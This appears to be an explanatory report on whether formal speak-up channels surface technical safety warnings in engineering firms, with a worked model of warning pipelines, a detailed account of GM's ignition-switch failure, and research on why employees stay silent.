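# Do formal speak-up channels surface technical safety problems in engineering organizations?

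## How a technical warning travels through a company

Speak-up channels are formal routes, such as hotlines, reporting systems and dissent procedures, by which an employee can raise a concern outside ordinary talk with a manager. In the European Union, every legal entity with 50 or more workers must operate a whistleblowing channel (Vandekerckhove, *Whistleblowing Management Systems and Speak-Up Cultures*, 2026). Companies set up many of these channels to address corruption. *Effective speak-up arrangements for whistle-blowers* (2016), a study for the accountants' association ACCA, covers four organizations, one of which is an engineering company with more than 300,000 employees. The company created its hotline and other channels after the press exposed a string of bribery scandals, and its compliance staff grew tenfold.

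A technical warning is evidence or an expert judgment that a product or system may be dangerous, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. For example, an engineer may notice that a valve sticks, or calculate that a margin is smaller than assumed in the design. The warning has an effect only if it reaches a decision-maker, meaning a person or body with authority to stop, delay or change the product. It usually goes through several handovers between the engineer and the decision-maker.

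### The routes

A warning ordinarily goes through line management, from an employee through successive managers to the top. For the ACCA study, researchers interviewed 26 people who run speak-up channels at the engineering company, a bank, a hospital trust and a national government. Respondents at all four thought a direct conversation with the line manager was ideal but conceded that it does not always work. One obvious problem is that the manager may be responsible for the decision the employee is questioning.

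Design and safety reviews give engineers a scheduled time to present evidence to colleagues, including some from outside the team, before a product moves to its next stage. These reviews help most with problems that someone has found before the meeting.

An engineer who still disagrees after a manager or a review has made a decision can use a formal dissent procedure to record the disagreement and have someone outside the original decision review it. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes NASA's procedure, in which the dissenter brings data and can take the case up level by level, as far as the agency's head. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has one procedure for drafts still under review and another for settled positions. *Stifling Dissent*, a comparison of US agencies by the watchdog group POGO, distinguishes channels that only make leaders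 aware of a disagreement from those meant to investigate it and reach a conclusion. The second kind is found mostly at agencies where the disagreements are technical. POGO found few public cases in which a dissent channel had led to change.

Safety reporting systems collect accounts of hazards, errors and near misses from many people so that analysts can look for patterns. They are better suited to finding a fault that recurs in small ways than to handling one engineer's doubt about tomorrow's launch. The British confidential reporting service CIRAS calls reporting channels a "hygiene factor" in *Are you listening really listening*, meaning that people stay quiet without them, but having them is not enough.

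An ethics hotline takes reports by phone or online, often through a contractor. Call-center staff ask scripted questions, tell callers who will receive the concern, and let them withdraw it at that point. The contractor then sends the report to the company, usually to its compliance office. Vandekerckhove counts even an outsourced hotline as an internal channel because the report ends up with the company.

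An ombuds office is more informal. The ombuds listens in confidence, sets out options and "helps in getting information where it needs to go", as Hedeen and Rowe's *Working Definition of an Organizational Ombuds* (2026) puts it. The office is independent of management and reports to the highest level possible, according to *What Is an Organizational Ombuds* (2022), but it does not decide whether a product ships. The bank and the hospital trust in the ACCA study also paid for an outside legal advice line, whose advisers serve the employee's interest, not the employer's.

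The board of directors has final authority inside the company, but few engineers write to it. It normally learns of a danger from executives or from the office that handles the speak-up channels, so Vandekerckhove wants that office to have direct and unrestricted access to directors. Outside the company, regulators may be able to order a recall or ground a fleet. The press can make a danger public but cannot stop anything itself.

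### Danger without a culprit

A misconduct report is a report that someone has broken a law or company policy. According to *A Comparative Study of Speak-up Arrangements in Banking, Engineering, and Healthcare Sectors*, the definition of whistleblowing that scholars use most covers "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices". The international standard, ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), is wider and counts any "action(s) or omission(s) that can cause harm" as wrongdoing. It gives risks to public health and safety as examples, and includes harm that has not happened yet. Many technical warnings would fit this definition, but somebody must still have done something or failed to do it. ISO defines an investigation as a process for finding out whether wrongdoing has occurred, is occurring or is likely to occur.

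An investigator looking for wrongdoing can often settle an allegation of bribery by checking the accounts. The same approach can miss a technical problem, such as a batch of welds that crack a little sooner than the design predicted. Every welder may have followed the procedure and every manager may have signed the papers honestly. The investigator would then be right to find no wrongdoing and close the case, but the welds would stay in service.

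The evidence also tends to be thin when it would be most useful. An engineer may have two odd readings out of several hundred and a theory about the cause. Legal protection can depend on how strong the evidence is. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a government-led effort to build artificial general intelligence, recommends widening the test in a US whistleblower law that requires a "substantial and specific danger", so that a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely is enough. Two odd readings might meet the wider test but would be unlikely to meet the existing one.

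Few people have the expertise to assess a technical warning. A compliance lawyer can read an expense claim, but perhaps a dozen people in a company can tell whether a hairline crack matters in a particular joint, and some of them designed it. Having so few people with the relevant knowledge also makes confidentiality harder to protect. If three people ran a test, a report that cites it nearly identifies the reporter, and Vandekerckhove lists small teams and professional affiliations among the things that can give a reporter away. Time may also be short, because a product release may be days away. EU rules allow a company seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give some information on how it handled it, which Vandekerckhove thinks may be "too little too late" to keep a reporter's trust.

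Technical warnings can still get through a hotline. Interviewees at all four organizations in the ACCA study said that at least half of the concerns they received were not about wrongdoing, and specialist operators had learned to look for operational risks behind them. Vandekerckhove advises companies not to divide their channels by type of wrongdoing, because the company, not the reporter, should sort reports. He also wants whoever first assesses a report to ask whether there is an immediate risk to safety. A well-run hotline can therefore get a technical warning to an engineer if the person who opens the report recognizes that one should see it.

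At an AI company, the warning may be based on a model evaluation, a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. For example, an evaluation might check whether the model can help an attacker break into a computer network. Company staff and outside evaluators, including government bodies, run these tests before or after release.

### Five steps and some arithmetic

A warning must pass through five steps to have an effect: recognition, reporting, intake, escalation and decision. Suppose a company makes brake controllers for elevators, and a relay sticks twice in 400 cycles during cold-chamber tests.

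*Recognition* means that a test engineer sees the two failures as a possible danger instead of blaming a faulty test rig. *Reporting* means that she tells somebody, by any route. At *intake*, someone receives the report, classifies it and assigns a person to it. If a clerk files it under warranty costs, it will probably no longer be treated as a safety matter. *Escalation* passes the concern to someone with more authority. At the *decision* step, the head of products, who can halt shipments, has to act.

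Suppose the relay really is dangerous and each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time. The warning then gets all the way through 33% of the time (0.8⁵), even though the company sounds fairly healthy.

Companies that want to do better often start by encouraging reporting with training, posters, and a promise that nobody will suffer retaliation. If every engineer who recognized a danger then reported it, four steps at 80% would remain, and the figure would rise to 41%.

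Adding a second route helps more. Suppose the company sets up a dissent procedure beside line management, with its own reporting, intake and escalation. At 80% per step, each route carries a warning through those three steps 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and loses it 48.8% of the time. If the routes fail independently, both lose it about 23.8% of the time (0.488²), so at least one delivers it 76.2% of the time. Multiplying by 0.8 for recognition and by 0.8 for decision gives an overall success rate of about 49%.

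| Arrangement | Calculation | Warnings that get through |
|---|---|---|
| One route | 0.8⁵ | 33% |
| One route, perfect reporting | 0.8⁴ | 41% |
| Two independent routes | 0.8² × (1 − 0.488²) | 49% |
| Three independent routes | 0.8² × (1 − 0.488³) | 57% |
| Any number of routes | at most 0.8² | 64% |

The ceiling is 64% because every route starts with the same engineer and ends with the same head of products. If the engineer does not notice the danger, there is nothing to report, and if the head of products will not stop shipments, extra copies of the warning make no difference. Improving those two steps helps about as much as improving reporting. With a single route, raising recognition and decision from 80% to 90% each also brings the total to 41%, and it raises the ceiling for extra routes to 81%.

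The 80% is a round number, and real rates will vary by company and by step. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) cites earlier research in which people raised about 44% of their safety concerns. If the reporting step has that rate and the other steps stay at 80%, a single route delivers 18% of warnings.

The calculation for a single route requires only that each 80% be the chance that a warning passes a step once it has reached it. The figures for two or more routes also require independence, meaning that the failure of one route doesn't make the failure of another more likely. That assumption is optimistic. An engineer who says nothing to her manager because she fears for her job will probably not call the hotline either, and two intake desks may ask the same expert and get the same wrong answer. If the two routes always failed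 together, the second would add nothing and the total would drop back to 33%, so most real pairs of routes probably fall between 33% and 49%.

*Safety Listening in High-Risk Situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) describes a near miss in 2017, when the crew of Air Canada 759 mistakenly lined up to land on a taxiway where other aircraft were waiting. The crew saw lights and asked the tower about them. The controller replied, correctly, that nobody else was on the runway, and the crew accepted the answer. Then someone in one of the waiting planes called out on the open channel that the aircraft was over the taxiway, and the controller ordered it to abort the landing. This second warning was independent in that it came from someone who could see the plane and did not rely on what the crew and the tower had just agreed.

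### Why disasters make a skewed record

Much of the detailed evidence about failed warnings comes from disasters, because official inquiries investigate them. The records on the GM ignition switch, the Boeing 737 MAX and the two lost space shuttles show in detail how a channel fails, but they cannot be used to estimate how often that happens.

Suppose engineers at each of two companies spot 100 dangerous faults, and 90 of the warnings get through at one company but only 10 at the other. Disasters at both companies come only from the warnings that don't get through. Someone who reads only the disaster files will therefore find a lost warning in every file and won't be able to tell which company is which.

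Research on aviation accidents has the same limit. Noort and colleagues studied cockpit voice transcripts from 172 accidents and found that the crew had spoken up about a hazard in all but two. Speaking up is therefore not enough to prevent an accident. The study can't show whether it usually helps, because it left out normal flights and near misses, including those where a first officer spoke up, the captain listened and the plane landed safely. Pandolfo and colleagues added near misses to their sample. In *Safety listening*, Pandolfo (2025) later analyzed 412 incidents and found that good responses to concerns helped crews recover their grasp of the situation, which in turn reduced the severity of the outcome. The wider range of outcomes makes this better evidence that the listener matters. But it still comes only from incidents, and only from cockpits, where a few people settle in seconds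 the kind of concern that might take a company months and several departments to resolve.

Hindsight distorts the record in a different way. People who know how a story ended tend to think the ending was more predictable than it was, and to judge the decision by its result. In the classic case, Pearl Harbor, some of the information available before the attack suggested a Japanese move against the Panama Canal. An essay at History News Network points out that an investigator could dismiss that information as noise only after the attack. Roberta Wohlstetter's remark about Pearl Harbor, "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear", is quoted by the 9/11 Commission in *Foresight-and Hindsight*.

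The head of products in the elevator example may have received forty other memos that quarter about parts that turned out to be fine. Some concerns are mistaken, and a good listener turns them down. Pandolfo and colleagues describe a captain who blamed a warning horn on the trim setting, while the first officer could see that the trim was in order and told him so. But the horn was sounding because of the flaps. The crew continued the takeoff while they tried to work out the cause, and the plane crashed. A manager with forty memos also has to allow for the possibility that someone can explain a problem wrongly when the danger is real. An investigator would need to read the other forty memos to judge whether the one about the relay should have stood out.

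## How GM came to treat a deadly switch fault as an inconvenience

On February 7, 2014, General Motors told the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that the ignition switch in 619,122 of its small cars could slip out of the "run" position. Two more notices in the next seven weeks brought the US total to 2,190,934 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with GM. GM has acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have kept the front airbags from deploying. A later count, in Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017), links the switches to 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

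Customers and GM's own test drivers began complaining about the switch almost as soon as the first cars went on sale in 2002. For most of the next decade, the people who handled those complaints thought the problem was only an annoyance.

Two long accounts explain how that happened. The first is *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), which traces the delay through emails, meeting papers and interviews. GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor and chairman of the law firm Jenner & Block, to write it. The second is a statement of facts that GM admitted in 2015, in an agreement with the Department of Justice that deferred a criminal prosecution.

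### From a loose key to a dead airbag

Inside the switch, a spring presses a small plunger into a notch to hold the key at Run. GM's specification of March 2001 required at least 15 newton-centimeters of torque to turn the key from Run to Accessory. A switch that just met the specification would turn under a weight of about three-quarters of a kilogram hanging two centimeters from the key's axis. A weaker switch would turn under less, so a heavy key ring or the driver's knee could be enough.

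When the key turns out of the Run position, the engine stops, the driver loses power steering and power brakes, and the module that fires the airbags loses power. GM had designed the airbags to shut down with the ignition so that they would not go off in parked cars, as Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* explains. The fault therefore made a crash more likely and disabled the airbags at the same time.

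The switch repeatedly scored "Not OK" on torque in the supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002. Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer responsible for it, wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told the supplier to "maintain present course". The switch went into the Saturn Ion in 2002 and the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2004. That year, after GM engineers stalled a Cobalt by grazing the key, one of them forwarded the complaint to DeGiorgio and asked whether there was a torque specification and whether the car met it. DeGiorgio never replied, according to Fortune (2014). The engineer had asked the right person the right question, but nothing in GM's procedures alerted anyone that it had gone unanswered.

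### A question of cost

GM opened the first of six engineering inquiries into the switch in November 2004. The engineers took their ideas to two committees that considered changes to cars in production. One committee included engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle, Valukas wrote, so that they would recognize when a fault in one system affected another. The presentation they received on March 1, 2005 listed two possible "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. GM closed the inquiry that month without action because no fix offered "an acceptable business case". At one point it rejected a change to the head of the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

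This was an ordinary way to treat a convenience complaint, which competes for money with every other possible improvement. A suspected safety defect was supposed to follow a separate path. The product investigations group would examine it and present it at a weekly screening meeting, a review committee would make a recommendation, and three vice presidents would decide on a recall. Once GM determined that a defect was related to safety, it had five working days to notify NHTSA. Anton Valukas, a former prosecutor, told senators that the debate about cost came from the failure to recognize a safety defect (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014).

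In June 2005 two GM executives in charge of safety drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could easily turn off the ignition. That summer the product investigations group took the problem to the screening meeting, where those present decided it was not a safety concern. Nobody there seems to have realized that turning off the ignition also disabled the airbags, though other people at GM had understood this since at least 2001, according to the company's internal documents.

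The engineers also underestimated the danger of the stall itself. They believed drivers could still steer, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), but steering without power assistance takes much more effort. The Cobalt's vehicle performance manager was not thinking about the airbags either, but he thought at the time that the sudden loss of power steering and brakes could be a safety problem. He believed GM should fix it whatever the cost, but his view did not prevail.

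GM's failure to connect the switch to the airbags explains much of the delay, but people at GM had enough information to call the switch dangerous without that link. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* cites a 1976 judgment against GM in which a federal court treated a car that stops running as an obvious hazard. In 2010, GM recalled Cobalts over a separate steering fault and acknowledged that losing power steering was by itself a safety defect. The ignition switch caused the same loss and several others, but GM did not reconsider its earlier decision to classify the switch fault as an inconvenience.

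### Near misses that look like successes

Most stalls ended with a shaken driver at the side of the road. Each such stall could count as a warning or as more evidence that drivers can cope when the engine cuts out.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants read about a manager running an uncrewed space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as well as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed. In a second task, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover when a storm threatened to damage it. Those who had learned of earlier near misses were more willing to drive, even though everyone was told the same odds of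 damage.

The experiments used brief scenarios with no real stakes, but their results fit what happened in June 2005. Two safety executives switched off a Cobalt with a knee, were unharmed, and then let GM say publicly that the condition was not a safety concern. In a related process called normalization of deviance, an organization gets used to a known departure from its design over a period of years.

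### Words to avoid

In February 2005 GM sent dealers a notice that described the fault accurately, including the stalls, and suggested that customers take unnecessary items off their key rings. Later that year GM replaced it with a formal service bulletin that left out the word "stall", so a dealer who searched for the word a customer would naturally use could not find it. Dealers had an insert that narrowed the slot in the key to a hole, which reduced the key ring's leverage, but only about 430 customers received one between 2005 and 2014.

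GM later admitted that its senior manager of product investigations ordered the omission to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. Steven Oakley, who drafted the bulletin, told Valukas that "stall" was a "hot" word because it might suggest that GM should recall the car, according to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014). Someone who removes a word because a regulator may see a safety problem in it has at least considered that there may be one, which makes an innocent misclassification less plausible.

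Oakley had taken over his job from Courtland Kelley, who had pressed GM over safety problems and ended up in a dead-end post, according to The Truth About Cars' *GM Corporate Culture Silenced Whistleblower Over Fuel-Leak Recall* (2014). Oakley said on three occasions that he had felt pressure to describe something as a convenience issue instead of calling it a safety problem. Bloomberg Businessweek's *GM Punished Those Who Spoke For Safety* quotes his explanation that he had seen Kelley "pushed out of the job for doing just that". This is one man's recollection of his own motives, but Kelley's treatment may have discouraged Oakley from warning GM about a different fault in a different car.

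GM later trained engineers to avoid certain words. Slides from a January 31, 2008 session for interior-trim engineers, which NHTSA (2014) attached to its order, list more than 60 "judgment words" to keep out of reports and presentations. Some are absurd, such as "Kevorkianesque", "rolling sarcophagus" and "you're toast". Others are words an engineer would need to report a hazard: "dangerous", "defect", "failure", "problem", "safety" and "serious". Engineers were to write "issue", "condition" or "matter" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

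Some of the advice was sound. "Visible crack 25mm long" is more useful than "failed", and the trainers also told engineers to make sure that risks were "addressed and closed out". The slides included memos that had embarrassed Ford and DaimlerChrysler, which suggests that GM was worried about lawsuits. But intake clerks look for words like "dangerous" when they sort reports, and the trainers listed "This is a safety and security issue" among comments that do not help solve problems. The session took place more than two years after GM had classified the switch, so it cannot have caused that decision and at most made the mistake harder to correct.

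### Committees without an owner

Valukas heard two nicknames for how people behaved in meetings. In the "GM nod", everyone agreed to a plan, then left the room and did nothing. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed at others to show that the responsibility was somebody else's. The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released* quotes his finding of "a troubling disavowal of responsibility made possible by a proliferation of committees". The World Socialist Web Site (2014) quotes passages from the report describing committees that had no identifiable decision-maker and rarely kept minutes. GM dismissed 15 employees, but Valukas and chief executive Mary Barra both agreed before Congress that the nod and the salute went well beyond those 15 (Geier, 2014).

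When an inquiry closes without a named owner or a written record of what was decided, by whom and why, the next person has little to challenge. GM opened a second inquiry in May 2005, two months after closing the first, because it was having to buy back Cobalts. The engineers agreed to change the key, then dropped the idea. One of them wrote, "This issue has been around since man first lumbered out of [the] sea". GM did not change the key until 2009.

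In April 2006 DeGiorgio quietly approved a stronger switch with a longer plunger for new cars, but kept the old part number, against GM's practice. The new cars were safer, but older cars stayed on the road with the weaker switch, and the two switches looked the same from the outside. In early 2012 an investigator asked him about changes that might explain the pattern of crashes, and he said there had been none that mattered. A March 2007 note in another inquiry's file recorded the change, but the investigators hadn't found it.

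### What outsiders and lawyers saw

People outside GM were the first to connect the switch with the airbags. Two teenagers died in a Cobalt in Wisconsin in October 2006, and the police officer who examined the car reported in February 2007 that the ignition seemed to have been in the Accessory position, "preventing the airbags from deploying". Researchers at Indiana University came to the same view that April and cited GM's own bulletin.

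In spring 2007, NHTSA asked GM about airbag failures. GM assigned an engineer to track the crashes, and its product investigations group took the matter to the screening meeting in May but then did nothing more. NHTSA also missed chances to act. The Department of Transportation has acknowledged that the agency reviewed Cobalt airbag data in 2007 and 2010 and decided each time that it lacked the data to open a formal investigation.

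GM's lawyers saw the crashes one lawsuit at a time, but by early 2011 some had recognized a pattern. An engineer had told them the airbags failed when the ignition was off. One lawyer worried that the safety investigators were neglecting the cases, and in July 2011 the legal department called a meeting with them, which was unusual. The group assigned an investigator, who had made little progress by March 2012. Meanwhile, outside counsel warned that GM might have to pay punitive damages.

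The breakthrough came in the spring of 2012, when an engineer at a salvage yard noticed how easily the key turned in an old Cobalt. The group sent someone to a bait and tackle shop for a fish-weighing scale to measure the force. Within a day, an electrical engineer had found the 2005 bulletin and reported the probable cause to his boss, who told a senior safety manager and a GM lawyer. Measurements with better equipment confirmed the low torque in May.

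That July, a newly hired lawyer asked colleagues why GM had not recalled the Cobalt. They replied that the engineers were working on a solution, and the new lawyer concluded that the legal department had done all it could. Michael Millikin, who headed the department as GM's general counsel, said he learned of the defect only in February 2014. An article in ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, suggests as an explanation that junior lawyers tend to stay within the ordinary chain of command unless they are nearly certain of a problem. But GM's own engineers had measured the fault by the summer of 2012.

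The matter still did not enter the formal recall process. Staff met at long intervals to look for an affordable remedy and to work out why later cars seemed unaffected. The explanation came in April 2013 from a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Georgia. An expert working for the family's lawyer had taken apart old and new switches and compared them, and the lawyer confronted DeGiorgio with x-ray photographs at a deposition. GM took about ten more months to announce a recall. Its decision-makers met on December 17, 2013, made no decision, and did not meet again until January 31, according to NHTSA (2014). The fifteenth death that GM acknowledges occurred after the spring of 2012.

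### How far to trust a report the company paid for

Valukas's law firm, Jenner & Block, was already GM's outside counsel when the board hired him (Insurance Journal, 2014), and he signed the 2015 agreement with prosecutors as one of GM's attorneys. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called his report a whitewash and said he had ignored 2,004 reports of deaths and injuries that GM had filed with NHTSA on the recalled models. In a follow-up letter, the Center for Auto Safety (2014) added that he had not examined what the head of product investigations would have learned from those reports. The World Socialist Web Site doubted that GM's engineers could have been ignorant of how the airbags worked.

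DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report* relays Barra's account that Valukas had found no conspiracy and no trade-off between safety and cost. But the next year, Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx said GM had "actively concealed the truth" (Michigan Public, 2015), and GM agreed to forfeit $900 million.

Valukas responded to doubts about his independence by telling the Senate that GM had given his team unrestricted access to witnesses and documents. The team interviewed more than 230 people, collected over 41 million documents, and checked what employees said against the documents. He left the question of civil and criminal responsibility to the authorities.

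The prosecutors agreed with him that the engineers who closed the 2005 inquiries were not thinking about the airbags. They were more critical of GM's conduct in 2012 and 2013, when, GM admitted, some staff took "affirmative steps" to keep a known defect outside the normal process and gave NHTSA a misleading picture of how quickly GM handled recalls. GM negotiated the prosecutors' text too, but it had strong reason to resist these admissions, which makes them the better evidence about the last two years before the recall.

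### Would a hotline have helped?

Whether a safety hotline would have helped depends on the year. In 2005, most of the people at GM who knew about the stalls would have had no reason to call one, because they did not think the stalls were a safety problem. They were already reporting the stalls through engineering inquiries and test-drive comments. A hotline would have given them one more way to report that customers found the stalls annoying.

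The vehicle performance manager and Oakley are the exceptions, because each had some sense that the stall was dangerous. A protected channel might have encouraged them to press the point. But intake staff would probably have sent the report to product investigations, which had looked at the switch that summer and had not pursued it. To change the outcome, someone at intake would have had to ask a new question, such as which systems lose power when the key turns. An engineer who knew the airbag module could have answered that quickly.

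A hotline could have done much more in the summer of 2012. By then, several employees knew that the fault could kill and that nobody had started the recall process. Reporting this to someone outside the group who had access to the three vice presidents would have required no new engineering insight. It would also have been close to reporting misconduct, which hotlines handle best.

### Speak Up for Safety

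GM announced its Speak Up for Safety program on April 10, 2014, while Valukas was still investigating. Barra wanted employees to raise concerns "quickly and forcefully" and promised them recognition, according to Automotive Fleet's *GM Creates Safety Program for Employees* (2014). In the same announcement, GM confirmed that it had put two engineers on paid leave over the switch.

Lean Blog's *GM's Speak Up for Safety Program* (2014) argued that GM was addressing the wrong problem, because employees had spoken up for over a decade and leaders had not listened. That is largely right about the switch, although it leaves out Oakley's fear. GM also made changes on the listening side. Barra told staff in a speech GM released that June that the company had added 35 safety investigators and put one vice president in charge of safety. NHTSA's order bars GM from delaying a recall meeting on the grounds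 that it has not yet found the precise cause or a remedy, which GM did in 2012 and 2013. That rule outlasts the order's three-year term, as do GM's commitments to keep a reporting process, enforce its policy against retaliation, and disavow the word list in training.

Employees, customers, suppliers and dealers can submit safety concerns to General Motors by phone, app, email or website. The company's *Speak Up For Safety* describes a dedicated safety team that passes each concern to the appropriate department for evaluation and, where necessary, escalation. GM counts employees' submissions as a measure of their engagement in safety, and considers commitment to safety when it evaluates their performance. This gives employees a reason to report, but the number of submissions is a poor measure of how well GM responds to them.

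The program's reporting site accepts concerns about past and present General Motors products but sends potential problems with future ones to PRTS, the company's engineering problem-tracking system. Valukas cites a November 2004 PRTS record for the first switch inquiry, which closed without action. An engineer who found a weak switch in a prototype today would therefore first report it in the same system.

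Recalls have followed from employees' reports. In 2014 a student working at GM reported a fault he had found in his father's 2004 Cadillac, and the company recalled more than 10,000 older cars, according to Georgia Tech's *Report from co-op student helps spur GM safety recall* (2014). The program was still producing recalls in 2026, and three of them have clear dates:

| Fault | Who reported it | Report | Recall approved | Days |
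|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer case built without an oil tube | GM engineer | April 14, 2026 | April 30, 2026 | 16 |
| Loose nut in the steering gear | GM quality manager | May 28, 2026 | June 18, 2026 | 21 |
| Worn transmission valve | Customer | November 5, 2025 | February 5, 2026 | 92 |

The first recall involved only a few dozen vehicles, which GM identified from supplier and service records, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V289*. The steering recall covered about 26,500. GM knew of no injuries from any of the three faults, so in these cases the warnings came in time to be useful. By contrast, GM took about 20 months to recall the cars with the faulty switch when it already knew they were dangerous.

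These successes don't show what share of warnings the program catches. Measuring that would require the number of reports GM received and rejected, and some way to find the hazards nobody reported. The three faults were also easy to recognize as dangerous, because they could lock the wheels or let the steering come loose. Another case suggests that the channel can handle less dramatic problems too. In December 2025 an employee used GM's internal safety system to report that some Corvettes failed to warn drivers about a broken turn signal, and 107 days later GM approved a recall of nearly 33,000 cars.

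The transmission case more closely resembles the earlier switch problem. After a customer reported a lockup and a collision with a guardrail, investigators searched two years of field data and found 13 reports that might involve the same condition, the earliest from November 2023.

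## Why engineers stay silent or soften bad news

Steven Oakley said he felt pressure to play down safety problems at GM because he had seen a colleague pushed aside for raising them. Some employees elsewhere have given researchers much the same reason for keeping a concern to themselves. Others expected nobody to act on it, didn't want to embarrass a boss they liked, or thought they needed more proof first.

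### What forty employees left unsaid

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees from finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss, and only about half were generally comfortable speaking up.

Another quarter could speak only to certain people or about certain subjects. Most of them could discuss a particular task or project but not wider problems in the organization. An engineer in that position might tell her boss about a cracked weld but not mention that the test schedule is too short to find other cracks.

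Most of those interviewed gave more than one reason for keeping quiet:

| Reason for silence | People, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Too junior, new or inexperienced | 13 |
| Others would see them as a troublemaker or complainer | 12 |
| The organization's structure or culture discouraged it | 12 |
| It could damage a relationship they relied on | 11 |
| It would change nothing | 10 |
| Punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion | 9 |
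| It could hurt or embarrass someone else | 8 |
| An unsupportive or unapproachable supervisor | 8 |

Fear of punishment ranked fairly low among people's reasons for staying silent. More people worried about what colleagues would think of them, which was a practical concern because they needed those colleagues for information and cooperation. A company can forbid managers to dismiss someone for raising a concern, but it will find it much harder to stop coworkers from withholding information from that person.

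The most common reason was low standing. IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, that also linked silence to feeling less powerful than others at work.

The 40 people were part-time MBA students at one university who volunteered for the study, so they were probably more ambitious than most employees. Some older research cited by Milliken and colleagues found that people filter bad news most when they want promotion and distrust their supervisor, although the results are inconsistent. The figure of 34 out of 40 may therefore be high for a typical workforce. It also doesn't measure what share of concerns go unspoken, because someone who kept quiet once in four years counts the same as someone who keeps quiet every week.

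### Fear and futility

Some employees stay silent out of fear that they will suffer for speaking up, and others out of futility, because they expect it to change nothing. In the 40 interviews, nine people mentioned punishment and ten mentioned futility, but fear was the more common reason if it includes fear of being disliked or labeled.

In a much larger survey of 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organizations, *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, Knoll, Neves and colleagues also found little difference between silence from futility (average score 2.56) and silence from fear (2.51). James Detert and Amy Edmondson, who interviewed employees of a large technology company, put more weight on fear. Adam Smith, Esq., a website about law firms, quotes their conclusion that people were holding back because they were afraid, not because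 they had "checked out". But that doesn't rule out futility, since someone can care about a problem and still think it pointless to mention it.

One of Milliken's interviewees, who worked at an electronics firm, was frustrated, as were his colleagues, that part of a system did not work properly and that "nobody in Texas is responding". A promise of protection from retaliation would not have helped him, because he needed an answer from Texas. A research engineer in the same study thought his employer rewarded people who "go along with the plan". A prompt, polite answer would probably not have changed how he saw his chances of promotion.

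Many people stay silent both because they fear retaliation and because they think reporting is futile, so removing one obstacle helps less than it might seem to. Suppose 100 engineers each recognize a danger. Fear is enough to stop 30 of them and futility is enough to stop 30, with 20 in both groups, so 40 stay silent. Removing all fear of retaliation would lead only ten more to report, because the other 20 frightened engineers would still see no point. The overlap is probably large in real companies too. In Knoll's survey, people who scored high on one kind of silence tended to score high on the other, with a correlation of 0.66 (1 would be a perfect match).

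The same survey gives some support for treating silence from fear and silence from futility separately. Teams with a more open manager had less of both, but the link was stronger for futility. A company-wide climate of openness had a modest link with futility and no clear link with fear. If that holds generally, a chief executive's announcement that everyone should speak up will do little for people who are afraid. But the survey did not follow people over time, so it can't show that an open manager causes employees to speak. Teams that already talk freely may rate their manager as more open.

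When employees stay silent because they think speaking up is futile, an obvious remedy is for the company to answer concerns in writing, stating what it decided, who decided it and why. Even a refusal shows the employee that somebody read her concern, and it gives her reasons she can challenge. Employees who stay silent out of fear need confidentiality and protection. These remedies can conflict, since a company that takes anonymous reports but has no way to reply may reassure frightened employees while convincing them that nobody is listening.

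### Rules nobody wrote down

Some employees stay silent even when their company has given them ways to speak up. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) looked for an explanation in the beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. They first interviewed more than 230 employees from all levels, regions and functions of the technology company, according to Edmondson's HR Magazine article *The importance of psychological safety*. They then ran a survey to see whether other people held the same beliefs, and two more studies to develop questions that could measure them.

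They identified five rules. The right-hand column below applies each to an engineer who doubts the safety of a part.

| Unspoken rule | What the engineer does |
|---|---|
| People take criticism of their work personally | Says nothing to the team that chose the part |
| Have solid data or a solution before you speak | Waits for another failure |
| Don't show up your boss in front of his superiors | Leaves the part out when a vice president visits |
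| Talk to the boss in private before speaking publicly | Misses the design review while waiting for a meeting |
| Pointing out problems harms your career | Hopes somebody else will mention it |

Several of these rules are usually good manners. Most managers prefer to hear about a problem before a meeting, and people soon stop listening to an engineer who raises every half-formed worry. The rules become harmful when people follow them automatically, even if a public meeting is the last chance to stop something.

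People who believed more strongly in unwritten rules against speaking up tended to stay silent more, even after Detert and Edmondson controlled for other known causes of silence. Interviewees had also withheld ideas for improvements, which suggests that people don't stay silent only when they have worked out that a particular manager will punish bad news.

Detert and Edmondson think people learn the rules early, from parents, teachers and sports coaches. Knoll and colleagues argue that the workplace also shapes them. In their data, team membership accounted for about 23% of the differences in how strongly people believed the rules. Most of the variation was therefore between people in the same team, who had the same manager and hotline.

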